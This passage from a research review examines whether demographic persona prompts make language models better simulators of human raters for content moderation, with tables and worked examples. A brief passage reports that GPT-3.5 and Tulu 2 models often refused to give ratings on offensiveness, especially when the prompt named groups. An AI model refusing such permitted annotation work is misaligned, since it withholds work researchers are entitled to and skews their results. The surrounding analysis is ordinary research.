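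Disagreement within a group matters for slurs that some members have reclaimed and others still find insulting. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises even studies with human raters for comparing an in-group with an out-group, as if all people of colour experienced hate in the same way. A supporter of demographic profiles could respond by adding more detail to the prompt, but a more detailed profile fits fewer real people, which leaves fewer people to check the result against.

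### Simulated raters and real ones

Even an accurate simulation could do harm if a platform used it instead of asking people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use generative models in place of human participants in research and product development. Speed was a stated motive in 14 of them, cost in eight, adding demographic diversity in eight, and protecting people from harm in six. All these motives apply to moderation, which is slow, expensive and often distressing work.

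Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome some of the obstacles to replacing human participants. For example, a model's information about public attitudes dates from its training, so in moderation it could miss a recent change in how a community uses a word. But they argue that replacing participants also takes power away from them, which greater accuracy would not restore. A model given a Black persona cannot do what Black raters can, such as refuse a task, withdraw their data, object to the policy or report bad practice to a regulator or a journalist. Several proposals also recommend simulating the same groups that researchers have historically excluded.

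*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them. According to *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), platforms rarely disclose the demographics of their moderation teams, so outsiders might not notice if a platform replaced human moderators with models.

A supporter can reply that a persona prompt replaces nobody if the alternative is a prompt with no profile. This argument is convincing for a small forum that could never pay a panel of raters, but much less so for a large company that already employs them. Agnew and colleagues also concede that the technical obstacles do not weaken the case for sparing people harmful work. The dispute is about who gets a say, so alignment scores, which measure how closely ratings match, cannot settle it.

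### What a group average reveals about one person

The second objection starts from the fact that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Inferring a member's view from that average is the ecological fallacy, which Gordon and colleagues tried to avoid. In the invented example below, 100 members of each of two groups rate the same post from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
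|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Group B | 6 | 19 | 30 | 29 | 16 | 3.3 |

The 0.3-point gap is about as large as the one Pei and Jurgens found between Black and White raters. Yet one could pair 90 of the 100 people in group B with someone in group A who gave the same rating. Fifty-five people in group B rated the post no higher than group A's average, and 35 people in group A rated it above group B's average.

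The label is almost useless for predicting an individual's rating. Guessing 3.15 for everybody gives a root-mean-square error of 1.143 points, and guessing 3.0 for group A and 3.3 for group B only reduces it to 1.134. Group membership explains 1.7% of the variance in the ratings.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups improves predictions of their toxicity ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people, a sample of the data that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version kept these layers but shuffled people among the groups, which removed the layers' demographic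 meaning.

Adding group layers made no significant difference. For women, the macro-F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order.

This result is compatible with Gordon and colleagues' finding that group information improved predictions, because they compared it with having no information about the rater. Orlikowski and colleagues tested what group information adds once a model has already learned from a person's past ratings. A persona prompt normally comes with no past ratings, so the null result applies to it only indirectly. Orlikowski and colleagues also allow that a group can serve as a starting guess about a stranger, and they expect it to help more when posts are about that group.

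In a follow-up closer to persona prompting, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings on five tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. A line above each text gave the rater's race, age, gender and education. These descriptions improved predictions about new texts for raters seen in training, but an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For raters not seen in training, the descriptions gave a negligible benefit over the text alone.

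The descriptions helped mainly for raters whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model was apparently using them to identify individuals. If the data include only one Asian graduate aged 60 to 69, for example, the description works like a name. The same effect might explain part of the gain that Fleisig and colleagues got from describing raters in a sentence.

### How much of the variation a profile explains

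Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated the share of variance in subjective ratings that raters' characteristics explain across ten datasets. Their regression allowed each text its own average rating.

| Data | Share explained by rater characteristics |
|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 2.9% |
| Sap and colleagues' toxicity ratings | 4.5% |
| The toxicity dataset behind jury learning | 10.6% |
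| US presidential vote, 2012 survey | 71.9% |

The share was below 10% in nine of the ten datasets. Even these figures may overstate how much demographics explain, because the toxicity dataset with 10.6% also records attitudes and behaviour, such as media habits. Hu and Collier included the presidential vote for comparison, and it shows that people's characteristics can be very informative when the question divides people along party lines. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and all other factors together accounted for the remaining 8%.

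Hu and Collier then prompted six models with and without rater characteristics. On Sap and colleagues' data, GPT-4's average error rose slightly with a persona, from 0.70 to 0.74 points, while that of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters fell from 1.70 to 0.91. Rater characteristics explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of the Llama model's improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a prompt format that suited it better.

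They also gave models questions from an election survey, where people's characteristics explained the answers to some questions better than others. Their best-fitting model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on real answers could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, models with personas often captured none of it. Most of the moderation datasets are in that range.

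Using these percentages as evidence against profiles has a serious weakness, because the regression gives each characteristic a single effect across all posts. Suppose a group rates attacks on itself 0.5 points higher than other people do, and rates harmless posts in its own slang 0.5 points lower. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the two differences cancel out and the regression shows no effect, even though group membership is quite informative about how someone rates every post.

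Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for effects of this kind by combining rater characteristics with hundreds of features of the text. In both POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But in POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't show that such effects are absent.

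Their result for POPQUORN also conflicts with the racial gap that Pei and Jurgens reported. Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because their analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others on everything. There are only 262 raters, each with about 50 ratings, so a few unusually strict raters can produce an apparent group difference if the analysis treats all their ratings as independent.

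Other recent evidence suggests that demographics matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined posts that split raters into opposing camps, and found a link between the split and raters' ethnicity in all but one of its toxicity and hate speech datasets. Such posts may be a small share of a dataset, but they are among those where the choice of rater matters most.

A supporter can also answer that a platform seldom needs to predict one person's rating. In the invented table, 45% of group B and 35% of group A rate the post 4 or 5. With a million people in each group, 100,000 more people would be offended in group B, even though the label explains under 2% of the variance. A system that averages over many raters needs only the group's shift, because personal differences (the last term in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' equation) largely cancel out. This is probably the strongest answer, but the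 model must still estimate the group's shift correctly for each kind of post.

### How experiments could tell the objections apart

"Changes little" here refers to how closely a model's ratings match a group's, since many individual ratings can change. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, added profiles to prompts for 17 models on seven datasets, and in extreme cases more than 80% of a model's answers changed. However, they found no text on which all 17 models changed their answers. That is a demanding standard, but the result fits the idea that much of the change depends on the model rather than on what the profile means.

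The two objections lead to different expectations about the same measurements. A placebo profile here is one with shuffled or irrelevant personal details.

| Measurement | If profiles trigger stereotypes | If profiles contain little useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning effect by group | Negative for particular groups, in many models | Near zero, with no consistent pattern |
| Posts on which groups agree | Ratings still move in the stereotyped direction | Any movement has no consistent direction |
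| Real and placebo profiles | Real profiles have a different effect | Both have about the same effect |

This comparison requires reporting the conditioning effect separately for each group. If a profile raises the alignment score by 0.03 for White raters and lowers it by 0.03 for Black raters, the average change is zero, which hides a systematic harm to Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust averages.

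Both objections could also apply to the same profile. If men and women rate a post alike, knowing that a rater is a woman doesn't help predict her rating, but a model that associates women with taking more offence will still shift its prediction away from women's actual ratings. In the second row of the table, the profile adds no useful information, and the stereotype accounts for the entire shift.

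## Whose judgements a model reproduces when no group is named

People who argue for demographic profiles assume that a model already leans towards some groups' judgements when the prompt names no group. Researchers check this by comparing the model's ratings from the no-profile baseline with each group's reference ratings. If the model had no lean, its ratings would be about equally close to every group's.

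### The gap between White and Black raters

Occhipinti and colleagues made this comparison with 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models and 12 were instruction-tuned. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets. There were 7,210 texts in all, and each had about six human ratings. Only the offensiveness task resembles moderation.

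Averaged over the three tasks, alignment scores were higher with White raters than with Black raters, by 0.047 for instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for base models. Instruction-tuned models were 0.19 rating steps further from Black raters than from White raters, so matching Black raters would require moving an extra 19 of every 100 ratings by one step. For base models, it would require moving an extra 36. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher overall than base models, a larger difference than the racial gap among instruction-tuned models.

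On offensiveness alone, the average gap for instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, or about 0.09 steps, and three of the 12 models were no closer to White raters than to Black raters. At least among instruction-tuned models, which operators would normally use, the lean toward White raters is therefore weakest on the task that matters most for moderation.

Sun, Pei and colleagues tested nine models on POPQUORN in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. They measured how far each model's rating was from a group's average rating of the same text. On offensiveness, GPT-3.5 was 0.32 points further from Black raters than from White raters, and GPT-4 was 0.22 points further. Six of the nine models were significantly closer to White raters, two showed no detectable difference, and a small Tulu 2 model was slightly closer to Black raters.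 On politeness, all nine were closer to White raters.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compares ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings from POPQUORN instead of group averages. On offensiveness, Black raters' ratings were 0.22 points further from GPT-4o's than White raters' were, and 0.19 points further from Claude's. On politeness, both gaps were about 0.15 points. Together, the demographic characteristics explained only 1.2% to 1.6% of the variation in distance between model and rater, and Schäfer and colleagues call the effects small.

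These three studies all use the same POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, so they are not independent confirmations. The dataset has only a few dozen Black raters, and a few unusual ones could skew the results of all three studies in the same way.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, had used volunteers from 87 countries to test whether older systems agreed with some demographic groups more than others. They concluded that datasets and models align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. For GPT-4, the evidence of a racial difference comes mostly from a task about which actions are socially acceptable, where its answers correlated at 0.70 with White participants' ratings and 0.57 with Black participants'. On 300 examples from a hate speech dataset, the correlations were 0.38 for White participants, 0.37 for Black participants and 0.39 for Asian participants.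 Perspective, the scoring service, matched White participants less closely than any other ethnic group.

### How uneven data can create a gap

A model can show a gap on these measures even when it predicts both groups' views equally well. In a hypothetical example, 25% of both Black and White raters would choose A for a comment, 50% B and 25% C, and a model predicts exactly those percentages. The dataset has ratings from seven White people and one Black person, about the usual ratio in POPQUORN.

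| | Against one rater | Against seven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected alignment score | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Chance that the model's top choice is also the raters' most common answer | 50% | 74% |

The model predicts both groups' opinions perfectly, but it appears to favour White raters by 0.12, more than twice the gap that Occhipinti and colleagues found for instruction-tuned models. One person's rating is a noisy sample of their group's opinion, and the model can't predict the noise.

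Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text, recalculating the gaps, and averaging over 20 such draws. For base models, the gaps shrank substantially and a few changed direction, so most of the apparent lean came from the number of raters. For instruction-tuned models, the gaps also shrank, but with the tasks pooled, all 12 models remained closer to White raters than to Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about which group the models are closest to, not about the size of the gaps, and the figure of 0.047 is best read as an overestimate.

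Their other check, mode accuracy, does not depend on how widely a model spreads its probability. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models mostly grew by this measure. But mode accuracy also favours the group with more raters, as the second row of the table shows, so this result is weaker support than the check with one rating per group.

The same problem probably inflates the gaps that Sun and colleagues found, because they compared models with group averages. White and Asian raters gave the comments similar average offensiveness ratings, 1.87 and 1.91 out of 5, while Black raters averaged 2.10. Yet GPT-4 was 0.22 points further from both Asian and Black raters than from White raters. A likely reason is that each Asian or Black average was based on few ratings. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model with one person at a time, so their figure of about 0.2 points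 is a better estimate for POPQUORN.

### Difficult posts and strict raters

Alipour and colleagues make the strongest challenge to claims that models lean towards some demographic groups' judgements. They suggest that gaps in a model's agreement with different groups may reflect three confounders, meaning other factors that differ between the groups.

A model can agree more often with White raters than with Black raters because the White raters were given easier posts. Suppose it agrees with 80% of raters on easy posts and 40% on hard ones, regardless of the raters' race. If 70% of the posts that White raters saw were easy, it would agree with them 68% of the time. If half of the posts that Black raters saw were easy, it would agree with them 60% of the time. The eight-point gap would be due entirely to the difference in the posts each group received.

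Another confounder is sensitivity, or how readily a rater calls a post offensive compared with others who saw it. A model that tends to give high ratings will agree more with sensitive raters. If a dataset happens to include a few very sensitive women, such a model will seem biased towards women's judgements. The remaining confounder is agreement within a group, since no single rating can match every member of a group that disagrees.

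Models also differ in how strict they are. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed 33 models and thousands of human raters on one scale, using 70 comments from Measuring Hate Speech that each had more than 200 human ratings. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). If one group of raters is more sensitive than another, switching models could therefore widen, close or reverse the gap in how closely the model matches each group, even if both models know the same things about the groups.

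Alipour and colleagues tested which gaps are reliable by comparing the ratings of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 219,000 ratings from five datasets. Four of the datasets are described above, and the fifth is the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of 44,232 online posts. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated with each group's average ratings.

| Dataset | White | Black | Asian |
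|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues' posts | 0.80 | 0.72 | not included |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Santy and colleagues' hate speech examples | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The gap between White and Black raters was the only one that appeared in all five datasets, and Gemini showed it too. Other gaps varied by dataset. GPT-4o mini was closer to Asian raters than to Black raters in three datasets, but the reverse was true in Measuring Hate Speech. *Demographic (Mis)Alignment of LLMs' Perception of Offensiveness* describes a similar pattern for three other models on three of these datasets. Most differences between groups were not significant, but some between Black and White raters were systematic.

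The result for Santy and colleagues' examples is surprising because GPT-4 had shown almost no racial gap on largely the same ratings. One model may lean towards a group's judgements even if another model from the same company does not.

White raters were the majority in all five datasets where the gap appeared, so their averages contained less noise, which could account for part of the gap. But the number of raters can't explain everything, because GPT-4o mini matched Hispanic raters best in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, with a correlation of 0.61, even though they were only about 6.5% of the sample. When Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its average, the gap between White and Black raters got smaller. For Gemini, it was no longer clearly different from zero in two of the datasets.

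Alipour and colleagues then used a regression to predict whether a model and an individual rater would choose the same label, which happened about 60% of the time. Race, gender and dataset gave a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, from 0 to 1) of 0.015. Adding the three confounders and the rater's label raised it to 0.213. In the published abstract, they conclude that the confounders account for more of the variation in alignment than demographic traits do.

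That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't mean that the confounders explain the racial gap. A factor can explain most of the variation between ratings and still be equally common in both groups. Adding the confounders moved the coefficient for Black raters further from zero, from −0.071 to −0.118. If a model matches a White rater 60% of the time, those figures imply that it would match a comparable Black rater about 58% of the time without the confounders and 57% with them.

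This increase may be an artefact. Alipour and colleagues measure agreement by how close a rater's label is to the average label of the rater's group. If the rater is the only Black person who rated a post, that average is the rater's own label, so the agreement is automatically perfect. The regression then predicts that the model will match that rater more often than it does, and the shortfall may appear as an effect of race. Conversely, controlling for sensitivity can remove a real difference between groups, as the severity adjustment in Measuring Hate Speech can, which would hide some of the model's lean.

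The checks by Occhipinti and colleagues therefore answer only part of the challenge, because they deal well with the number of raters but not with the difficulty of the texts. Each group's score covers only the texts its members rated, and Black raters rated only about two thirds of the POPQUORN comments. The regressions by Sun and colleagues and by Schäfer and colleagues do allow for differences between texts, and the latter also allow for unusually strict or lenient raters. Since the gap between White and Black raters appears despite these different precautions, it is probably real for many models. But it is small, and the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier and from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters.

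### Education, age and gender

There is little evidence that models lean towards college-educated raters when judging offensiveness. Pooled over three tasks, the judgements of all 23 models tested by Occhipinti and colleagues were closest to those of college-educated raters. But on offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high school education or less. The pooled result came largely from politeness, where all 12 were closest to college-educated raters.

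Schäfer and colleagues likewise found no effect of education in the offensiveness ratings. For politeness, the ratings from GPT-4o and Claude were generally 0.3 to 0.6 points further from those of people who had not finished high school than from those of people with more education. However, the less educated group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. An operator has little reason to assume that a moderation model already reflects graduates' judgements.

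Age is harder to judge. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest, but the closest age group changed from task to task. Schäfer and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude were about 0.01 points further from a rater's offensiveness rating for each additional year of the rater's age. That figure is rounded, so a 40-year difference could mean a gap of 0.2 to 0.6 points, at least as large as the racial gap. GPT-4's hate speech labels also correlated better with the ratings of people in their twenties (0.42) than with those of people in their fifties (0.25), though the older group gave only 199 ratings. Chat models may well lean towards younger people on offensiveness, but Alipour and colleagues did not include age, so nobody has tested this across datasets as carefully as race.

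The studies found almost no lean towards either men's or women's judgements. Occhipinti and colleagues found average gaps below 0.01, or 0.04 rating steps. On offensiveness, there was no detectable difference for eight of Sun and colleagues' nine models, or for GPT-4o or Claude. Alipour and colleagues found clear differences in only two of their five datasets, and these pointed in opposite directions. A profile that says a rater is a man or a woman therefore has almost no existing lean to correct. GPT-4 matched non-binary raters slightly less well than men or women in Santy and colleagues' hate speech data, but most of the other studies left non-binary raters out because there were too few.

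## Whether a rater profile moves the model towards the group it names

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-tuned models the rater was Black moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters, lowering the alignment score by 0.074. Without a profile, the models' alignment score was 0.023 lower with Black raters than with White raters, so the drop was about three times the gap that the profile might have corrected.

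### The effect on a single comment

As a formula, the conditioning effect for group $g$ on one comment is

$$\Delta s = s(p_g,q_g)-s(p_\varnothing,q_g)$$

Here $q_g$ is the distribution of ratings that members of group $g$ gave the comment, $p_g$ is the model's distribution when the prompt contains that group's profile, and $p_\varnothing$ is its distribution with no profile. These were the full ratings that people and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the sarcastic comment about abortion laws.

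| | A | B | C | D | E | Average, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.375 |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Model, man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Model, woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.05 |

Scoring the model against the men means comparing their running totals from A to D. The men's totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and the model's totals without a profile are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The differences add up to 0.97. Dividing this sum by four and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.76. With the man's profile, the differences add up to 0.35, so the score rises to 0.91 and the conditioning effect is about 0.15. The same calculation for the women gives 0.64 without a profile and 0.67 with one, an effect of about 0.04.

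Both effects are positive, but the second is hard to count as a success. The men and the women had the same average rating, yet the woman's profile made the model's average drop from far too high to far too low. Scoring the model's answers under the *man's* profile against the women's ratings gives 0.80, so telling the model that the rater was a man would have matched these women better than telling it she was a woman. The model's ratings started too high, and a moderate reduction would have helped with either group.

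With four raters per group, the result also depends heavily on each rater's choice. If the woman who chose E had chosen A, the conditioning effect for women would have been 0.41. If one of the women who chose A had chosen D, it would have been −0.34. A profile's effect can therefore be judged only from averages over many comments.

### Base models gain and instruction-tuned models do not

Occhipinti and colleagues computed such averages for each of their 23 models. Each profile was a line, placed above the question, with one or two facts about the rater's gender, age, race or education. This produced about 268,000 comparisons per model across the three tasks (offensiveness, politeness and intimacy).

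Profiles improved alignment in 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, and the average effect was close to zero. Larger instruction-tuned models matched human raters better overall (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of size), but size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016).

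The gain in base models has little practical value, because instruction-tuned models start 0.077 ahead. An operator would do better to use an instruction-tuned model without a profile than a base model with one.

It is also weak evidence that base models know how groups differ. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, averaging 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfectly even, while instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27. A perfectly even spread gives an average rating of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, but people's average offensiveness rating in POPQUORN is about 0.22. A base model can therefore move closer to nearly every group just by rating comments as less offensive, and most profiles did lower base models' ratings on this task.

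Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with mode accuracy, which ignores spread, and the average gain for base models grew to 0.032. This rules out the explanation that the profiles only changed the shape of a nearly flat distribution, but it doesn't rule out a general move towards milder ratings. "Not offensive at all" and its equivalents are the most common human answer across the three tasks, so a base model that chose the lowest option more often would gain on mode accuracy whichever group the prompt named.

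### Losses that the average conceals

The near-zero average for instruction-tuned models combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Across the three tasks, profiles improved alignment with White raters, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree. They reduced it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Black raters had the largest loss, at 0.033.

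Most of that loss came from offensiveness. On politeness, profiles did not reduce alignment with any minority group, and on intimacy the only reliable loss was 0.018 for Black raters. The table gives the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models. Its first two columns use the 0 to 1 rating scale, where 0.25 is one step, such as from B to C.

| Profile | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in the model's rating | Conditioning effect |
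|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |

An effect of −0.074 is equivalent to moving 30 of every 100 ratings one step further from Black raters' answers. Combining race and gender made the results worse, but by less than 0.109, the sum of the separate losses for Black raters and for women.

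The average effect on offensiveness was only −0.011, partly because the average weights every group equally and eight of the 16 single-attribute groups are age brackets. No age bracket had a clear effect in instruction-tuned models across the three tasks. Weighting groups by size would make the loss even harder to see. If 13% of raters are Black and their alignment falls by 0.074, a gain of 0.011 for everyone else brings the average change to about zero.

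Results varied a lot between models. Ministral 14B had the largest average loss on offensiveness, 0.080 across all groups, so part of the loss may come from how particular developers train their models.

The losses for minority groups held up in two checks. With mode accuracy, the effect kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the raters and the models, the 95% interval for Black women on offensiveness ran from −0.132 to −0.051. But POPQUORN has few Black raters, and resampling can't make up for that. The direction of the effect for Black raters is therefore more certain than its size, and the figure for Black women is based on even fewer people.

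### Exaggeration and a high starting point

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the shifts in the model's ratings to stereotypes. When the profile described a Black rater, ratings rose by about 1.5 times the actual difference between Black raters and the average. Ratings also rose when the profile described a woman, although women's ratings hardly differ from the average. Critics of profiles predict that models will exaggerate or invent group differences in this way.

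They also write that profiles raise instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings whichever group the prompt names, but their own figures contradict this. A White profile lowered ratings by 0.026, not far from White raters' real difference of −0.018, and a man's profile lowered them by 0.004. The models therefore moved in the right direction for both White and Black raters, which makes it unlikely that they simply assume any named group takes more offence.

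Comparing profiles with each other shows more clearly what the models have learned about the groups. Subtracting the White profile's shift from the Black profile's removes any effect they share, such as a general tendency to rate higher when a prompt mentions identity.

| Difference in offensiveness ratings | Human raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
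| Asian minus White | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |

On average, base models reproduced the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half. Both kinds of model also produced a difference between women and men that was absent from the human ratings, and this difference was more than twice as large in instruction-tuned models as in base models. These results support Occhipinti and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning is a source of the problem. However, companies usually change many things between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, so this comparison cannot show which part of the later training is responsible.

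Exaggeration alone can't explain why alignment with Black raters fell. If a model with no profile rated comments exactly as the average person does, its ratings would be 0.052 below those of Black raters. Raising them by 0.080 would put them 0.028 above, which is closer, so an exaggerated response to the profile would still have improved alignment.

The result changes if the model already rates comments too high. Let $b$ be the amount by which its ratings with no profile exceed the average person's. Its distance from Black raters' average is $|b-0.052|$ without the profile and $|b+0.028|$ with it, so the profile moves the model further from that average whenever $b$ is above 0.012. Even a perfectly accurate shift of 0.052 would move it further away if $b$ were above 0.026, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In the second row below, the model starts 0.10 too high, an illustrative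 figure.

| Model's starting excess | Distance from Black raters, no profile | After the actual shift of 0.080 | After an accurate shift of 0.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.128 | 0.100 |

Several of the results suggest that instruction-tuned models do start too high. When a model's whole distribution lies above a group's, the alignment score reduces to

$$s=1-(m_p-m_q),$$

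where $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the average ratings of the model and the group on the 0 to 1 scale. Every increase in the model's average rating then lowers the score by the same amount. The Black profile raised ratings by 0.080 and cost 0.074, and the woman's profile raised them by 0.039 and cost 0.035. Losses this close to the full shift are what one would expect if the models already rated most comments above these groups.

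Across all pairs of model and profile, changes in rating and alignment had a correlation of −0.93, and the relationship was almost as strong among models given the same profile. So the loss of alignment depended mostly on how much a profile raised the ratings. The profile for Black men raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.063 on average, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but the models' alignment with Black men still fell.

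The models' politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles generally raised the ratings, and larger increases went with better alignment (a correlation of 0.75). Yet Occhipinti and colleagues found that only five of 11 race and gender profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. On offensiveness, the task where profiles did the most damage, seven of 11 moved instruction-tuned models' ratings in the right direction.

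If the models' ratings did start above those of Black raters on nearly every comment, an accurate shift of 0.052 would have accounted for roughly 0.05 of the 0.074 loss. By that estimate, about two thirds of the loss comes from the high starting point and a third from exaggeration. Women rate comments much as everyone else does, so an accurate profile would have changed almost nothing, and nearly the whole loss comes from a shift that women's actual ratings don't support.

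The Asian profile doesn't fit this account. It raised the average rating by only 0.010 but reduced alignment by 0.035. It must have raised some ratings and lowered others, or changed their spread, in ways that did not match Asian raters' answers.

This suggests correcting a model's general strictness before judging its profiles, for example by adjusting its scores until their average matches that of human raters. With that correction, the Black profile would on average bring the model closer to Black raters, narrowing the gap from 0.052 to 0.028. The woman's profile would still move it further from women, widening the gap from 0.003 to 0.036. Occhipinti and colleagues did not run this test, and the averages could match even if the scores for individual comments were badly wrong.

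### Results from other models

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* reports more mixed results on the same Reddit comments. It compared each model's error with and without a group's name in the prompt, mainly using vicarious prompts. On offensiveness, naming the group brought GPT-3.5 closer to both Black and Asian raters, but naming Black raters made no detectable difference for GPT-4. On politeness, naming Black raters moved both models further from those raters.

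This is nearly the reverse of what Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black raters, where their instruction-tuned models did worse on offensiveness but no worse on politeness. A difference in the models' initial ratings could explain this. If GPT-3.5 initially rated comments as less offensive than Black raters did, raising its ratings would have helped. But Sun and colleagues analysed the absolute size of the errors, which does not show whether a model's ratings started too high or too low.

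Refusals are another possible reason. GPT-3.5 and the Tulu 2 models often refused to give a rating, especially for offensiveness and when the prompt named groups such as Black people. GPT-3.5's improvement may therefore partly reflect which comments it agreed to rate. Occhipinti and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the five options directly. Those options accounted for at least 99.7% of the probability in every instruction-tuned model, and adding a profile hardly changed that.

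In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every possible combination of attributes to see whether some work better than others. They used five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and averaged the results over three wordings. They scored agreement with individual human ratings using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

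On the POPQUORN offensiveness data, three of the five models did better with no profile than with any of the 31 combinations of rater attributes. Race was the only attribute that helped. Stating the rater's race raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256, and race appeared in all of Mistral's best combinations. Stating the rater's age lowered kappa from 0.248 to 0.152 for Gemma and from 0.186 to 0.131 for Llama.

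The benefit from race labels can coexist with the losses for Black raters because Kamruzzaman and colleagues calculated one kappa for all raters together, and most POPQUORN raters are White. A race label that improved predictions for White raters and worsened them for Black raters would probably still raise the overall kappa.

Profiles did better on toxicity, where four of the five models improved when the prompt contained one to three attributes. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's LGBTQ status and politics. The ratings came from the dataset used in jury learning, where rater characteristics explain more of the variance than they do in POPQUORN. Several of the helpful attributes, including politics and the importance of religion, are also more closely tied to a person's beliefs than race or age is.

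These gains are probably overestimates, because each comes from the best of 255 combinations, chosen and scored on the same data, and some combinations would beat the baseline by luck. The full set of eight attributes was never the best choice, and most of the models did significantly worse with it than with their best combination. A longer description of a rater doesn't necessarily produce a better imitation.

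*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on the separate questions in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Demographic personas made the models less confident but did not improve their agreement with human annotators. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) likewise found "inconsistent or negative gains" from adding demographics to prompts without further training.

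Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) compared personas with individual raters in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*. In one of their datasets, three Muslims or migrants in Britain and three researchers of Western background had labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Llama 2 13B labelled the same tweets under six personas matching these raters. Under the persona of a Muslim migrant man, the model's labels were closest to those of two of the Western researchers.

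With only six raters, that match could be a coincidence, and the model is from 2023. A more informative result is that the six personas agreed with one another much more than the six people did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 among the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's output.

### What is known about larger models

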